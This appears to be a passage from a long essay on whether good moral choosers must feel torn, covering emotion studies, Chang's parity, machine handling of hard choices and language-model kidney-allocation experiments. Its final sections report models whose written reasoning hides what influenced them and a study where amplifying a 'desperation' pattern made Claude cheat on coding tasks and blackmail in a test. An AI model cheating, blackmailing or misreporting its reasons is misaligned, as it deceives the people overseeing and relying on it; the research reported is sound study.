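None of this shows that emotion plays no part in judgements about Footbridge. Koop describes a 2008 experiment by Greene's group in which a second task slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. This is better evidence of a cause than the original response times, because the experimenters controlled the distraction. But Rosas and colleagues report that later attempts to change people's choices by distracting or hurrying them have had mixed results. The balance explanation also fits the liver case better than a contest between emotion and reasoning does.

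### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

A stronger test of whether emotion matters is to study people who have less of it. For "Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements" (2007), Michael Koenigs and colleagues recruited six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes. Such patients often show little compassion, shame or guilt, although their general intelligence is normal. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve who had no brain damage.

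Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more likely than other people to endorse killing someone to save lives in hard personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby. They answered much like everyone else in impersonal dilemmas, and they also rejected personal harms that had little justification. This pattern suggests that an intact ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps people resist sacrificing someone with their own hands when doing so would save more lives.

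Brain injuries provide stronger evidence of cause than scans do, because the damage came before the judgements. But the damage affects more than emotion. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, point out that the prefrontal cortex also helps people plan, weigh outcomes and take other people's perspectives. The patients may have given unusual answers because they did not realise how others would react to those answers. Such patients are also not simply unemotional. In another experiment in 2007, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that seven such patients were more likely than other people to reject unfair divisions of money, even though rejecting an offer left both players with nothing. Such rejections are usually attributed to anger.

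The results count against the view that a person needs strong feelings at the time to judge an act wrong, because the patients still condemned most of the acts that other people condemn. A sentimentalist can answer that the patients still had enough feeling, or that they needed emotion only to learn moral concepts, which they had done before their injuries.

Early brain injuries provide some evidence for the second answer. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both lied and stole without apparent remorse, and unlike most people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later studied a larger but still small group injured during childhood or adolescence. These patients were unusually willing to approve of breaking moral rules or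 hurting people for their own benefit, while patients injured as adults judged such acts normally.

This evidence suggests that moral judgement develops poorly without a working ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It doesn't show that emotion is the reason, because a child with this injury may also struggle to learn from punishment or to understand what other people are thinking.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths are another test case because they typically feel little guilt or empathy. They also typically have a history of harming people, but most have no obvious brain injury. If moral concepts depend on emotion, psychopaths might not see how hitting a classmate differs from talking in class. Researchers test this by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine.

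In a 1995 study of men in British secure hospitals, James Blair found that ten psychopaths distinguished much less between moral wrongs and breaches of convention than ten other patients did. Sentimentalists, including Nichols, have used this result to argue that emotion gives moral rules their special authority. But the psychopaths' mistake was the opposite of the one Blair had predicted. They treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, instead of saying that a moral wrong such as hitting would be acceptable with permission. Blair suggested that they might have been trying to show that they had reformed.

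Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to pick out which acts on a list people considered wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners in advance that half of the acts fit this description, so calling everything wrong gave no advantage. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components of the score did, as did intelligence.

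Sacrificial dilemmas show a similar pattern. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record, and found no significant difference in how the groups judged the dilemmas. With so few psychopaths, the study could have missed a modest difference. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall and colleagues found that people with stronger psychopathic traits judged somewhat differently, but the correlations were below 0.2.

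Psychopaths therefore seem to know fairly well which acts are wrong, even if they care less about it. Prinz could reply that a psychopath who passes the test knows only what other people call wrong. That is possible, but the test then can't support his theory, because he would count only the failures as evidence. Psychopaths also differ in how much they feel, and even severe psychopaths probably feel some fear, anger or pleasure, so these studies can't show how someone with no emotions would judge.

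### Disgust and other induced feelings

Experimenters can also change what people feel and then ask for a judgement. Because they assign people to conditions at random, a difference in judgements is evidence that the change in feeling caused it. Avramova and Inbar distinguish three claims that such experiments might support. The least controversial is that emotions follow moral judgements, as when someone becomes angry after deciding that a colleague has cheated. A stronger claim is that emotions make wrong acts seem worse. The strongest is that a feeling can make an otherwise neutral act seem morally wrong. They found very little support for this last claim.

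Some early experiments seemed to support the second claim. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that people judged moral violations more harshly after exposure to a bad smell, a dirty desk or a disgusting film. In a 2011 study by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, a bitter drink had a similar effect. The disgust had nothing to do with the acts being judged, so it could not have given anyone a reason to condemn them.

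Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined fifty published and unpublished studies of this kind. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings on a hundred-point scale have a standard deviation of twenty points, that is about two points. This may be an overestimate, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to essentially zero (−0.01).

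Tastes and smells produced the largest effects in their analysis. But in 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported eleven attempts to repeat the bitter-drink experiment, with 1,137 people in total, and found no overall effect.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that an unrelated feeling can make someone condemn an act. They are weaker evidence about feelings caused by the act itself. Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a man beating a helpless teenager and then judged other offenders. Anger about the beating made them harsher, but only when they believed the attacker had escaped punishment. The effect of the anger seems to have depended on a thought about justice, which a bad smell does not involve.

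Pleasant feelings also affect moral judgement, but their effects differ. According to Avramova and Inbar, people who had just watched a funny clip were more willing to push the man off the footbridge, which Greene's theory predicts if amusement weakens the aversion to pushing him. But people who felt elevation, the uplift of seeing someone do good, became less willing. The two feelings should have had the same effect if only the removal of unpleasant feeling mattered.

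### Being drawn to both options

None of the experiments on induced feelings made people feel torn. Studies of conflict itself mostly measure how people respond to a choice and look for correlations. Amy Krosch, Bernd Figner and Elke Weber (2012) found that people found a choice harder, and expected to worry more about it, when they also endorsed the values behind the option they rejected. A doctor who gives the liver to the sicker boy, but also believes strongly in waiting one's turn, would probably find the choice harder than a colleague who cares only about need.

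This fits Bernard Williams's view that a moral claim can still have force after someone decides against it. But the study is correlational, and people troubled by a choice may later overestimate how strongly they held the opposing values. The study also doesn't show whether the worry helped them.

André Mata argued in "Social Metacognition in Moral Judgment" (2019) that conflict helps people take the perspective of those who disagree with them. Someone who was drawn to both options has some idea of why another person might choose differently. Mata also linked cognitive conflict to less absolute verdicts on both options. If such verdicts are often correct in hard cases, being divided may help people reach them. A doctor could be divided in this way without being distressed, or could be distressed and see only one boy's claim.

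People can also notice a conflict without thinking hard about it. On the simplest version of dual-process theory, a person who refuses to push the man has reacted to the thought of killing and may never have considered the five. Michał Białek and Wim De Neys (2016) tested this by comparing ordinary sacrificial dilemmas with versions that reversed the numbers, so that more people would die than the killing would save. In the reversed versions, both the rule against killing and the numbers favour refusing. People who refused were less confident in the ordinary dilemmas than in the reversed ones, so they had apparently noticed that something counted in favour of the sacrifice.

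In a follow-up, *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), the two psychologists had people memorise a pattern of dots while they judged the dilemmas, which left less attention for deliberation. Those who refused to kill were still less confident when killing would save more lives than it took. This suggests that people register both considerations quickly, which weakens the contrast between an emotional reaction that ignores numbers and later reasoning that considers them. However, people can become less sure of an answer without feeling distressed.

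### A model of close choices

Psychologists often explain hesitation with evidence-accumulation models, the best known of which is the drift-diffusion model. Roughly, a marker starts halfway between two lines, one for each answer. Evidence moves the marker towards one line, while random noise pushes it back and forth. When it reaches a line, the person gives that answer.

How long this takes depends largely on the average speed at which evidence moves the marker (the drift rate), the distance to the lines (greater for a cautious person), and the time spent on everything else, such as seeing the options and pressing a button. The marker moves quickly and usually reaches the right line when the options are far apart, but when they are close it moves slowly and noise has more influence, so the person takes longer and makes more mistakes.

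Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, used this model to ask whether moral choices differ from choices about what people see. They showed 53 students in Zurich 73 pictures of scenes such as robbery, domestic abuse and sports. The students rated how serious a moral violation each picture showed and how much of its frame it filled. Then, in a scanner, they chose between pairs of pictures, picking the worse violation in some blocks and the larger picture in others. They had up to three seconds for each choice.

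The researchers defined conflict by how close the two options were:

conflict = 100 − difference between the two options

If a student rated one violation at 60 and another at 32, the difference was 28 and the conflict was 72. For a pair rated 60 and 56, the difference was 4 and the conflict was 96. In the best-fitting version of the model, the drift rate was proportional to the difference, so the marker would move seven times as fast for the first pair as for the second.

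The same version best fitted both the moral choices and the size choices. Students who were more cautious in moral choices also tended to be more cautious in size choices, with a correlation of 0.54. They were slower and less accurate when the options were close on the question they were answering, but closeness on the other question had no detectable effect. A moral choice counted as correct if it matched the student's own earlier rating.

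As two violations became closer in seriousness, brain activity rose in the dorsolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and in the back part of the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. As two pictures became closer in size, activity rose in visual areas and fell in the front part of the same junction. No area responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. But the areas that were more active during slow answers were largely the same for both tasks.

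Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain has a specialised system for handling moral conflict, perhaps because humans evolved in groups. Greene, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, takes nearly the opposite view, describing the field as the study of how general brain systems work together on problems that people call moral for other reasons.

The new results don't settle this disagreement. To compare two violations, the students had to work out what the people in the pictures were doing and intending, but comparing sizes didn't require this. The difference in results might reflect thinking about people in general rather than moral judgement in particular. Zhu and colleagues chose a simple visual task because judgements about gender or race, for example, could have prompted moral thoughts. Asking which of two people looks more tired might distinguish the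 two explanations, because it requires thinking about people but isn't a moral question.

The scans are also correlational. Zhu and colleagues cite a more direct test, *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, in which Obeso, Moisa and colleagues used magnetic pulses to interfere with the right temporoparietal junction. They found that the area plays a causal part in settling conflicts between money and moral considerations. This is good evidence that the area contributes to such choices, but not that it produces anguish.

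Conflict in the Zurich study was closer to cognitive conflict than to felt conflict. A student could find two robberies almost equally bad and feel bored rather than distressed. The students also didn't have to decide what anyone should do. Even the comparison with cognitive conflict is loose, because judging two wrongs to be similar needn't involve being drawn to incompatible options.

The model is still relevant to whether a good chooser must feel torn, because it reproduces some of the outward signs of being torn, including slow and inconsistent answers, from a difference between the options, some noise and a threshold. A computer running the model would also take longer over close cases, and hardly anyone would think it was suffering. Distress may add something to a human decision, but it isn't needed to explain why close choices take longer.

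### Choices with real consequences

Nobody dies in these experiments, and people may respond differently when they think someone will get hurt. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested this with mice in "Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys" (2018). Participants saw one cage with five mice and another with one. A machine was about to give the five a painful but not lethal shock, and pressing a button within twenty seconds would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that.

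About 84 per cent of the people who faced the real situation pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of a separate group who only imagined it. People's answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they would press the button, but did help to predict how they felt and thought about the decision.

This is a serious problem for using Footbridge to predict what people will do, but less of a problem for using it to study their feelings, which had some connection with their hypothetical answers. Mice are also a limited substitute for people. A participant who would spare five mice a shock might still refuse to harm one child to save five. A doctor choosing between two patients also has training, colleagues and a duty to both.

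Researchers can't ethically recreate her choice, so they rely on people who have faced similar ones, such as the soldiers and nurses in studies of moral injury. These people describe real anguish, but because researchers didn't assign some of them to feel it and others not to, the interviews can't show whether they would have chosen better or worse without it.

### What evidence can't decide

Suppose researchers found a woman who had never felt an emotion, but who told right from wrong as reliably as anyone else and gave good reasons. A rationalist would say she makes moral judgements, and Prinz would deny it. They could agree on every fact about her behaviour and brain and still disagree about this, because their dispute is over what counts as a moral judgement.

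If everyone who lost their emotions also lost the ability to tell right from wrong, that wouldn't settle the matter either. It would show that humans need emotion to judge, but not that emotion is part of what a judgement is, just as humans need a heartbeat to run but a heartbeat is not part of what running is.

Experiments can help show whether feeling helps people judge well, but only if there is a way to tell which judgements are good. In most of these studies, researchers recorded whether people chose the utilitarian option, not whether they chose correctly. Koenigs's patients were more willing to smother the baby. A utilitarian might think the injury had removed an obstacle to seeing what was right, while someone who believes parents must never kill their children would think it had damaged the patients' judgement.

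## Whether machines can recognise and settle a hard moral choice

Suppose the doctor knows every fact that could matter about both boys and still can't say which one should get the liver. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks some choices stay hard because of how the options compare, whatever the chooser knows or feels. If she is right, a machine that ranks patients by a single score can misjudge such choices even when all its data are correct.

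### Better, worse, equal or on a par

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes two options as "on a par" when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. People often overlook this possibility, which she calls parity. Typically, each option is better in some respects, and the two differ in kind but are roughly as valuable overall. Her examples include choosing between careers in medicine and architecture.

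The usual evidence for this is the small-improvement argument. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to a student of the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War the student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and neither option seemed better to him. Suppose he then learns that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought. He would probably still be undecided. The argument runs as follows:

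1. Joining is not better than staying, and staying is not better than joining.
2. Joining and being slightly more useful is better than joining.
3. Joining and being slightly more useful is still not better than staying.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying.
5. So joining and staying are not equally good.

This doesn't yet establish parity, because the options might be impossible to compare. Chang tried to rule that out in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), using the example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A very bad sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two can be compared. Chang then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She thinks a single small improvement can't turn a pair that can be compared into one that can't. If so,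 Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared too.

Critics point out that this resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The British philosopher John Broome thinks "better" is vague in a similar way, so there is no definite answer in the middle of the series. Others hold that one option is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that the student doesn't know which. Wang replies that the choice would stay hard even if the student knew exactly how useful he would be and how miserable his mother would become. This shows that the choice can be hard even when he has all the ordinary facts, but he might still not know how much those facts matter.

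The dispute is hard to settle, but a hospital may not need to. On any of these accounts, a small improvement to one option can still leave a thoughtful person undecided but will settle the choice for a scoring program.

### A score for two patients

Suppose a hospital ranks two adults by the years of life they would gain from a transplant and the number of people who depend on them, and counts each dependant as worth two years:

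score = years gained + 2 × dependants

A teacher would gain ten years and has one dependant, so her score is 12. A bus driver would gain six years and has three dependants, so his score is also 12. A tie like this is rare because her extra years must be exactly twice his extra dependants, and ties become rarer the more precisely the hospital measures years. If a new blood test shows that the teacher would gain one more month, her score rises to 12.08 and she gets the liver.

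If the two patients had equally strong claims, the program would be right to use the month as a tiebreaker. If their claims are on a par, the month slightly strengthens the teacher's claim but does not make it stronger than the driver's, so a doctor who is still undecided after hearing about the blood test has not overlooked anything.

No single score can represent this. If neither patient's claim is better, their scores must be equal. The driver's score must also equal the teacher's with her extra month. The teacher's score would then be the same with or without the month, although the month is an improvement.

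A programmer might try to fix the problem by treating scores within half a year of each other as ties. The month would then no longer decide between the teacher and the driver. But it should still decide between two otherwise identical patients, and under this rule it would not, so parity is different from a close score.

The weights also matter more than the extra month. If the hospital counts a dependant as 2.1 years instead of 2, the driver wins by 12.3 to 12.1 despite the teacher's extra month. Few people could explain why a dependant should count as 2 years rather than 2.1.

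### Settling a choice by commitment

Ruth Chang thinks people settle hard choices by committing to an option. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, gives the example of someone choosing between philosophy and law. When the reasons on each side run out, this person can commit to being a philosopher, and the commitment gives them a new reason to be one. If they instead drift into whichever career offers less resistance, they haven't committed to anything. According to the article, Chang thinks that machines, however sophisticated, can't make these commitments for us.

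Chang therefore wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person to make them, rather than flip a coin. She thinks the relation between the options always permits a random choice when they can't be compared or the chooser is uncertain about them, but never when they are on a par.

Chang's account is more convincing for choosing a career than for allocating a liver, because a woman who commits to philosophy is shaping her own life, while a doctor who commits to the teacher is deciding whether the driver lives. The driver's children could reasonably ask why the doctor's commitment should count against him. A lottery would at least give both patients the same chance. Chang allows for reasons that don't come from comparing the options, such as saving time, and fairness to the patients might be another. If so, the hospital could have a good reason to draw lots,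 even though parity alone doesn't provide one.

It is also unclear why a machine couldn't commit. If the reason is that nobody can commit on another person's behalf, just as a friend can't make someone a committed philosopher, then a doctor choosing between strangers couldn't commit either. Another possible reason is that machines have no will. A program could imitate commitment by choosing the driver and then giving dependants more weight, favouring parents from then on. Chang would presumably say that the program had changed a number without committing to anything. A defender of functional accounts could answer that a commitment is whatever plays this role in later decisions, which leads back to the dispute over whether function is enough without experience. Either way, a hospital might not want such a program, or such a doctor, because an earlier case would change how later patients were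 treated.

Commitment need not be painful. Sartre's student could calmly commit to joining the Free French, and a person can agonise for weeks and then drift into an option without committing to it. Parity is a relation between options, so even if Chang is right about it, she has not shown that a good chooser must feel torn.

### Wang's two problems

Wang accepts that some choices are hard in roughly Chang's sense, but thinks Chang says too little about how particular machines work. Wang distinguishes two problems. The identification problem is that current AI agents can't tell a hard choice from a choice between equals or one with a clearly best option. The resolution problem is that, even if they could, they have no way to reach a preference by deliberating.

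Wang traces the identification problem to optimisation. Many systems pursue several objectives by combining them into one score, as the program that compared the teacher and the driver did. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate and discards only those options that another option beats on one objective without losing on any other. It would keep both the teacher and the driver, since she would gain more years and he has more dependants. But it would also keep both patients if one would gain thirty years and had no dependants, and the other would gain a week and had one dependant. Hardly anyone would find the second choice hard, but the method leaves two options in both cases.

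According to Wang, this makes it difficult to align machines with human values, because those values often don't specify exactly how much of one is worth giving up for another. It also makes records of human choices a poor guide. Suppose three nurses each choose the teacher. One thinks her claim is stronger, one picks her at random, and one is undecided until long reflection changes what she cares about. A program trained on their choices gets the same data from all three. This could happen in practice, since several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys were unsure of their judgements.

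A hospital could reply that people have already made the hard choice. Wang describes a project in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but it increases transport time. The researchers plotted total deaths against unequal access across regions, and left policymakers to choose among the policies for which no alternative did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Once they have chosen, a program can apply the policy without treating any particular case as hard.

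This is a good defence of many programs. Wang agrees that people have long used ordinary software without requiring it to recognise hard choices, and that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to the driver. But a committee that fixes one rate of exchange also settles thousands of comparisons it never considered. Its members might be confident in the policy as a whole but undecided about the teacher and the driver.

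The resolution problem is whether a machine can then settle the choice. In Wang's sense, the student resolves his choice only if he deliberates and comes to prefer one option, which changes what he cares about. A machine can select an option at random or by going back to a single score, but neither method gives it a new preference. Some systems can adjust their own objectives, but Wang points out that they do so by methods that people designed for human purposes. A critic could say that parents and schools also shape how children come to revise their aims. Wang accepts that people are influenced in this way, but thinks they usually don't revise their aims under anyone else's authority.

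Wang is not sure that anyone should solve this problem. A machine that could change its priorities whenever it met a hard choice might pursue goals nobody wanted, and it would be harder to understand. People may also want to reserve some decisions for themselves. The main reason to build such a machine is that sometimes no person is available to decide and a random choice seems wrong.

### Machines that disagree with themselves or defer

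Wang also suggests a way round the identification problem. A system could hold several reasonable sets of weights at once and treat a choice as settled only if all of them favour the same option. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

Suppose the hospital thinks that a dependant could reasonably count for anything from 1.5 to 2.5 years. The scores would then be:

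| One dependant counts as | Teacher, 10 years | Teacher, 10 years and a month | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 11.50 | 11.58 | 10.50 |
| 2 years | 12.00 | 12.08 | 12.00 |
| 2.5 years | 12.50 | 12.58 | 13.50 |

The teacher scores higher under the lowest weighting and the driver scores higher under the highest, so the system reports a hard choice. The extra month breaks the tie in the middle row, but the other rows still give different results. If two patients differed only by that month, the one who gained more would score higher under every weighting, so this method does not wrongly treat all close scores as ties.

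It has a sharp cutoff, however. If the teacher would gain eleven years and a day, every weighting would favour her, so a single day can turn a hard choice into an easy one. Someone also has to decide that the range stops at 2.5 years and not 2.6. These are faults, but mistakes about the range do less harm than mistakes about a single weight. If the range is slightly too wide, a doctor has to look at a case the program could have settled.

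Wang proposes the method but has not tested it. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) present a related method that already works on historical data, although it deals with uncertainty about facts. They note that nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisations that place donated organs normally offer a kidney to compatible patients in order of priority, but it deteriorates while they look for a match. Offering it out of order may save it, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

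Their system estimates the chance, p, that one of the first hundred offers will succeed. The researchers set the cost of keeping a kidney that won't be accepted in time at 1, and the cost of needlessly breaking the order at β. The expected costs are:

keeping the order = 1 − p

breaking the order = β × p

These are equal when p is 1 ÷ (1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds. Each of two simple models recommends breaking the order if its range of plausible values for p lies entirely below two-thirds, recommends keeping the order if the range lies entirely above, and abstains if the range includes two-thirds. The system defers the case when both models abstain or contradict each other. On 21,574 kidneys, it settled 93.5 per cent of cases and deferred 6.5 per cent. A more complex model decided the deferred cases in the study, but in practice a person could review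 them.

This shows that designers can build a machine that stops when it doesn't know enough, but not that the machine can recognise parity. Suppose everyone knew that p was exactly 0.6. With β at 0.5, the system would recommend breaking the order. If someone thought that needlessly breaking the order was as bad as losing a kidney, β would be 1, the threshold would fall to one-half, and the system would recommend keeping it. More data about the kidney wouldn't settle that disagreement. To detect it, the system would need to hold several values of β, as Wang proposes.

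### The argument from undecidability

Massimo Passamonti's "Why Machines Can't Be Moral" (2024) gives a different reason to doubt that machines can settle moral questions. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop when run on that input. Passamonti argues that a machine reasoning about a moral question might therefore never reach an answer, and that nobody can always know in advance whether it will. He imagines a military drone that fails to choose between two actions because its reasoning never finishes, and concludes that such machines can't be moral agents.

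The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It rules out a single method that works for every possible program, but programmers can prove that particular programs stop. The UK's liver-ranking program works through a finite list of patients and then finishes. A programmer can also give an open-ended program a time limit, after which it takes the best option it has found or calls a doctor.

If human reasoning is a kind of computation, Turing's limit applies to people as well as machines, and a person might also deliberate for ever. If it isn't, that would be an important difference, but it needs evidence that Turing's theorem doesn't provide. In practice, people stop deliberating because they get tired or because the donor liver would become unusable. A doctor who decides at midnight because the surgeon needs an answer has no general method for telling whether her deliberation would have ended,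 yet nobody concludes that she is not a moral agent.

### Nine language models and one kidney

Wang's argument about optimisation doesn't apply directly to language models. A language model can discuss several values and write that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker. When looking at the evidence, it helps to distinguish expressed indecision, internal conflict and felt conflict. A model expresses indecision when it gives an indecisive answer, such as choosing a coin toss. It has internal conflict if parts of its processing push towards incompatible answers. Felt conflict would also require distress. A recorded message can express indecision without any internal conflict, and a machine might have internal conflict without feeling anything.

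The most detailed evidence on expressed indecision comes from the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues. They tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. They told the models that a patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

In the first experiment, when the two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people, who favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models differed more over dependants. When the choice was between a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old in all sixty runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97 per cent of the time. A user who consulted only one of these models would have had the impression that the answer was clear.

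A second experiment used eight types of patient, each young or old, a light or heavy drinker, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of 289 people. People generally put age before drinking, but some combinations of drinking and illness could outweigh a patient's youth. Both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of other traits, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 likewise favoured the lighter drinker. In a third experiment, the models agreed with people when one patient was better on every count, but often went against the majority in cases that divided people.

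The researchers then repeated the first experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin". The pairs came from a survey in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), in which 62 people each answered fifteen questions. They chose the coin in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

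The wording of the coin option does not seem to be the main reason the models avoided it. Dickerson and colleagues replaced it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose any of these, though the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

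They also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each word a model produces. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but they also often produced gibberish. The higher temperature had made their output more random, and there is no reason to think it had made them see the choice as harder. Here, expressed indecision is clearly poor evidence of what is going on inside a model.

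When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preference in about a third of the pairs. A person who did this would probably admit to being undecided. The model gave a definite answer each time, so its decisiveness did not show that one patient's claim was clearly stronger.

### What a coin toss means

The people may have flipped the coin for reasons other than parity, so their choices don't show that people recognise parity and models don't. McElfresh and colleagues found that when one patient had three drinks a week and an otherwise identical patient had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most chose to. These patients were not on a par in Chang's sense, because they differed in only one respect. People may have thought one drink too trivial to decide who lived.

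The survey also suggests that some people who would flip a coin lean towards the more popular patient. A separate group of sixty people had to choose a patient every time. If those who wanted the coin had no preference, their choices should have split evenly, giving the more popular patient about 77 per cent of the votes, but that patient received 83 per cent.

In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision, including that the patients are too similar, that both are very deserving, and that each is better in some respects. No single explanation fitted everyone. People may also want to avoid responsibility. Hadi Hosseini, who led the kidney study that Dickerson and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, suggested that people hesitate "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". None of these surveys measured distress, so they don't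 show how many participants felt torn.

Chang would also object to treating a coin flip as the correct answer to a hard choice, since she thinks parity never justifies one. By her standard, a model makes a mistake when it names a winner without recognising that the choice is hard and that a person should make it. Refusing to flip a coin is not in itself a mistake. The option "I need more information" doesn't test whether a model recognises a hard choice either, because in her view more information may not help.

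### Training models to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to correct the models. They trained four small to medium-sized open models further on 3,960 kidney choices by 132 people, then tested each model on ten new choices by each person. With the coin available, the best model, Qwen 3, predicted 66 per cent of people's answers, up from 45 per cent before the training. Simple statistical models trained on the same choices did about as well.

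Before this training, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it fairly often, but more than 60 per cent of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

The models may be better than these figures suggest. The training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, and people flip coins over different pairs. If everyone flipped a coin at random in 30 per cent of cases, a model that did the same would flip in only 30 per cent of the cases where a person did. The results show that training can easily make a model express indecision, but not that the model has learned to recognise when a choice is hard.

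In another test, the researchers showed full-sized models twenty choices by one person and asked them to predict that person's next twenty. Seeing the first twenty hardly improved the models' predictions, although simple statistical models learned a good deal from the same choices.

All nine models in the main experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Pollack and colleagues used a GPT-6-based agent in their 2026 work on kidneys, where it compared their system's rules with medical research. The agent could accept a rule, suggest the opposite action or ask for further review. These options allow for useful caution, but they don't show whether the agent would flip a coin between two patients. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models.

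### Stated reasons and actual causes

Researchers can also test whether a language model recognises a conflict by asking it to write out its reasoning before it answers. In "MoReBench" (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues scored models' reasoning about a thousand moral scenarios against criteria that experts had written for each one, such as noticing the relevant considerations and weighing the trade-offs. Models' results in mathematics and coding did not predict their scores. This test is more informative than a coin toss because a model can acknowledge both patients' claims and still choose one, but it assesses only what the model writes, which may not show whether it recognises the conflict.

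The reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested this in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when it saw the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The questions were mostly factual, so the rates might differ for moral ones.

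Moral questions produce similar discrepancies. Keenan Samway and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 600 trolley problems. The models tended to cite duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but cited consequences more when explaining their answers afterwards. At least one of these accounts of how they reached their answers must be incomplete. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral questions, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. Even a model that writes thoughtfully about duty may have been influenced by the form of the question.

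Research on moral dumbfounding suggests that people also misreport their reasons. The doctor might sincerely say that she chose the older boy because of his blood tests when meeting his mother had influenced her. So unreliable explanations don't show that models lack moral judgement, but they do make a model's statement that "I find this choice very difficult" weak evidence of internal conflict. Stronger evidence has to come from changing something inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

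### Emotion-like states

In "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model" (2026), Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. They did this partly by having the model process stories about characters who felt those emotions. They then artificially strengthened or weakened the patterns. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, and to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Strengthening the calm pattern made such behaviour less likely.

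Because the researchers changed the patterns directly, this is good evidence that the patterns affect what the model does. In some cases, strengthening the desperation pattern increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed, so a model's tone may reveal little about what is influencing it. A model could write calmly about two patients while something that works like distress influenced its choice, or write about anguish without having any such state.

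The researchers call these states functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels them. Misselhorn accepts desires defined by what they do, so on her view these states might be part of a functional moral agent. Véliz would say that desperation the model doesn't feel gives it no reason to care who gets the kidney.

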